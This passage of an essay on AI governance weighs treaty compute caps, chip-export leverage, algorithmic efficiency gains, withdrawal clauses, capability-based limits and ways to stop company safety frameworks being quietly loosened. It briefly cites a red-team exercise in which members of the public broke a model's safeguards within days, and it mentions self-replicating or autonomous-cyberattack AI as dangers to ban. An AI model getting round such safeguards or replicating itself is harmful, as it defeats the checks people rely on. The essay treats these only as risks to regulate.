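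A threat to restrict chip exports also has to be conditional. If the export controls Amodei wants to keep during negotiations would stay in place even after a deal, they would give China no reason to sign one. To use them as Salib and Goldstein suggest, Washington would have to offer to relax them in return for verified limits, or credibly threaten to tighten them. Relaxing them would help China build larger models, so the limits would have to be working first.

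Throttling would be less useful for punishing a later breach, because China would keep the chips it already had and a ban on new sales would take months or years to slow it down. The United States would have to rely mainly on its ability to resume racing.

Governments could make the threat more dependable by writing it into the agreement, as they did with the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. Chip sales could rise in stages as inspectors confirmed that each side was below the ceiling, and stop automatically if either side refused an inspection. China would then know what it would gain by complying, and a future president could not quietly drop the penalty to protect a trade truce. Beijing would probably ask for equivalent leverage over Washington, which its control of rare earths would provide.

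## Which structure copes better with changing capabilities

Inspectors and trade penalties can keep developers below a FLOP ceiling, but the ceiling can still become useless as better methods produce more capable models with the same computation. Company frameworks mostly avoid this problem by naming dangerous capabilities instead of FLOP, but a company can rewrite its framework at any time.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

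Suppose that training becomes g times more efficient each year, so a developer needs only 1/g of the FLOP to reach the same ability. After t years, a developer who obeys a fixed cap of C can train a model as capable as one that would have needed

**C · gᵗ**

FLOP when the cap took effect. To hold ability still, governments would have to lower the cap to C / gᵗ.

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues put g, the yearly increase in what a given amount of compute can achieve, at a factor of 3. After two years, their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to offset the increase.

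That rate is probably too low, because the 2024 study it comes from did not fully capture gains from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the study's lead author, Anson Ho, now guesses that the rate is about 10 when all training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Ho suggests that this guess could easily change.

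| Yearly gain in training efficiency (g) | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after two years | Cap that would hold ability still | Time for 16 H100 chips to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²² | 1 week |
| 50 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 hours |

The last column matters because the draft would let anyone keep 16 of these chips without declaring them. Ho's best guess is that governments would have to choose between two bad options within two years. They could leave the cap alone and let legal models match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs at the start of 2026. Or they could lower it to a level that someone with undeclared chips can reach in a week.

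*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers the end point of this trend, when a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model and limits on compute would stop working. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, concludes that governments hoping to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research too. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Lowering the cap late would also not affect models that developers had already trained.

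### What the estimates measure

A better-known figure measures the price of using a finished model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Better algorithms lower this price, but so do cheaper chips and competition that forces sellers to give up a premium, and neither of those changes what a developer can do with 10²⁴ FLOP of training. After removing those two effects, *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the contribution of better algorithms at about threefold a year.

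Estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2× to 6×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10×, but its individual results run from 2× to 400×, and it calls its method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least computation, and finds that the computation needed to reach a given level halves every two months.

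A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. While training runs grow about fivefold a year, developers benefit from this widening advantage without inventing anything new. A cap would stop that growth, so g could be well below 10.

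I would not build a treaty on that hope.

The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, and left out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks explain much of the recent progress. AI systems are also doing more of the research, which could raise g.

### Gains that a training cap misses

OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A ceiling on training computation set between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed its successor. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this, so the link between training computation and ability weakened but did not disappear.

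Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the compute an old model uses to generate training data for a new one would apparently not count. Inspectors could still block distillation in runs above 10²² FLOP by not approving it, because those runs may use only approved techniques.

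Numerical ceilings are harder to apply to the extra computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving in FLOP, or nearly two years of progress at the rate they use. Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities need a great deal of this computation, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. But inspectors would then have to check what questions the chips were being used to answer, as well as whether they were being used for training.

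### Lowering the number

The simplest fix is a cap that falls every year on a fixed schedule, but negotiators would have to guess g in advance. If they assumed 3 and the truth was 10, then after two years the cap would allow eleven times as much as they intended. With those numbers reversed, it would allow only an eleventh of what they intended and would ban a lot of harmless work.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a technical body could test the models that developers train legally, which would replace guesses about how much capability a compute cap allows. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP matched one that had needed 10²⁴ when the treaty began, the body would know that the same capability now took a tenth of the compute. It would learn this only after somebody had trained the model, so the cap would always be a little out of date.

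How far out of date a cap becomes depends on its adjustment clause. A change under the Montreal Protocol's procedure takes about a year, long enough for a cap to drift threefold or tenfold. Under MIRI's proposal, the head of the technical body could change the threshold at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days, during which a g of 10 (tenfold annual growth) adds about 21 per cent. The old threshold then returns unless the United States and China both approve the change.

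If the two governments deadlock, the ceiling loosens in effect, because the same number allows more capable systems every month. Negotiators could reverse this by having the ceiling fall on a schedule unless both governments agree to stop it. A government that found the schedule too harsh would then have to persuade the other or leave the agreement, so the terms for leaving would matter more.

| Agreement | How the numbers change | When it ends by itself | Notice for leaving |
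|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | All parties agree | Never, unless a party gives notice | Two years, ending it for everyone |
| New START | Ratified amendment | After 10 years, or up to 15 if extended | Three months |
| Kyoto Protocol | Ratified amendment | Each set of targets covers a fixed period | One year |
| Montreal Protocol | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote | Never | One year |
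| Paris Agreement | Each country files a new target every five years | Never | One year |
| MIRI's draft | Technical body for 30 days, then the US and China together | Never | One year |
| Finke's proposal | Parties approve conditions for raising the cap | After five years, or seven if extended | Four months |
| Company frameworks | The company alone, at any time | Never | None |

### When to raise a cap

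Finke worries that a cap could outlast its purpose. None of the treaties Finke surveys sets out conditions for deciding that its work is done and its limits can end. For AI, Finke grades seven possible "relaxation conditions", events that would let governments raise the cap, on four criteria.

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real risk even when companies try to game it. Sovereignty comes next, and means that a government stays free to change its mind. A condition is verifiable if everyone can tell when it has been met, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

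| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a party withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
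| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grade for incidents looks too high. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and that a period without incidents under a cap is poor evidence of what would happen without the cap.

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to withstand AI's effects, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to define sufficient progress. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have raised the cap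 too soon.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and the parties must approve them. If the parties cannot agree in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This is a sensible approach while the conditions are still unknown, but a government that wants the cap gone can refuse every proposal and wait for the deadline. The recommendation also has no step for lowering the cap, although Finke accepts that models would keep improving under it. Over five years a fixed cap loosens 243-fold if g is 3, and 100,000-fold if g is 10, so it could stop restraining anyone before the organisation had finished its work.

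### Is four months the right notice?

Finke would also let a party leave after extraordinary events, on four months' notice, the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, until then well behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. A member that gave notice the same day would be free to train without the agreement's limits on the day the data centre was ready.

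The timing leaves no room for delay. A member that took six weeks to spot the site and two more to decide would still be bound for eight weeks after the outsider opened its data centre. But the outsider would need some of that time to train its model, while members would already have data centres of their own.

The scenario also assumes a high cap, about what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. Under MIRI's much lower cap, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the limit in 12 days, and an outsider could put them in an existing building, so four months would be far too long. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shrink if the agreement restricts smaller data centres, as a falling cap would.

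When a member leaves in order to race, the others want as much warning as possible, because it may have been preparing for a year before it gave notice. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice and would make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, which a great power would probably refuse to do.

One notice period cannot suit both members that want to race and members facing a new outside rival. An AI agreement could keep a long notice period for members that want to race and add an escalator clause, like the one in the 1930 London Naval Treaty, that lets members exceed their ceilings when an outsider catches up.

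Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is a weak precedent, since Japan ended it by giving notice.

### Limiting abilities directly

A ban on AI systems that can copy themselves or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own would not become outdated the way FLOP limits do. Finke thinks such a ban might need no relaxation conditions, because it would target the danger itself, but concedes that nobody can yet specify one that developers could not get around.

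Choosing what a ceiling should measure is already difficult. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of ability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A ceiling of 165 on the general index would have blocked Astra and allowed Fable, even though Fable was better at software engineering, a skill that matters a great deal for automating AI research.

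The more serious problem is that inspectors can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then an order to delete it may be ineffective. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. A FLOP cap stops the training run before the model exists.

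Measurements of ability are more useful for adjusting other limits than as limits themselves. Lifland and colleagues propose using them to adjust minimum shares of computing power. They would use a combined index and ideally keep some tests private so that companies could not train for them. A treaty could set its FLOP cap the same way.

### Pledges that can change in weeks

Company frameworks have an advantage because their thresholds describe abilities. A model that can help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon is just as dangerous whether developers used 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²³ to train it. These thresholds also cover gains from post-training and longer reasoning, provided the company tests its models with both.

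Companies can also correct their frameworks faster than any treaty body could. Anthropic revised its framework four times between late February and late May 2026, loosening some terms and tightening others.

The Seoul commitments have no ratchet, and copying the Paris Agreement's ratchet would not be enough because it relies on numbers. A 60 per cent emissions cut is clearly deeper than a 50 per cent cut, but it is much harder to say whether "meaningful help" with a weapon is a stricter threshold than "substantially increased risk".

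A rule could compare what a framework and its revision require in particular situations, whatever their wording. An outside body would keep a public list of cases, such as a model that can automate AI research before its safeguards are ready, with two rivals close behind. For each case, the company would state what its framework requires, on a scale that runs from continuing, to adding safeguards, to withholding release, to stopping training. A revision would count as weaker if any answer moved toward continuing.

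Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite shows why the rule should look at each case separately. The company dropped its duty to pause when safeguards were not ready and several rivals were close, leaving it with no duty to delay in that case. It also took on a new duty to publish its reasoning for risky models it uses only internally. Adding the two changes together would hide the loss of the duty to pause, which the rule would flag.

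The rule should still let companies correct mistaken thresholds, but it could apply stricter terms at once and delay weaker ones for 90 days. An outside reviewer would also have to confirm that the evidence about the danger had changed before the weaker terms took effect. The weaker terms would never apply to a model that had already reached the old threshold.

Under that test, Anthropic could have argued that its biology tests no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. Its argument about competitors would not have counted, because a model is no less dangerous just because a rival is careless. Companies would object that the rule restricts careful developers while others race ahead, which is a reasonable objection as long as the rule is voluntary. California could largely address this by writing the rule into SB 53.

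The list of cases would need regular additions, because a list written in 2026 would miss any weakening in 2028 that showed up only in situations nobody had imagined in 2026. The body should be free to add cases every few months, but should have to give a public reason for removing one.
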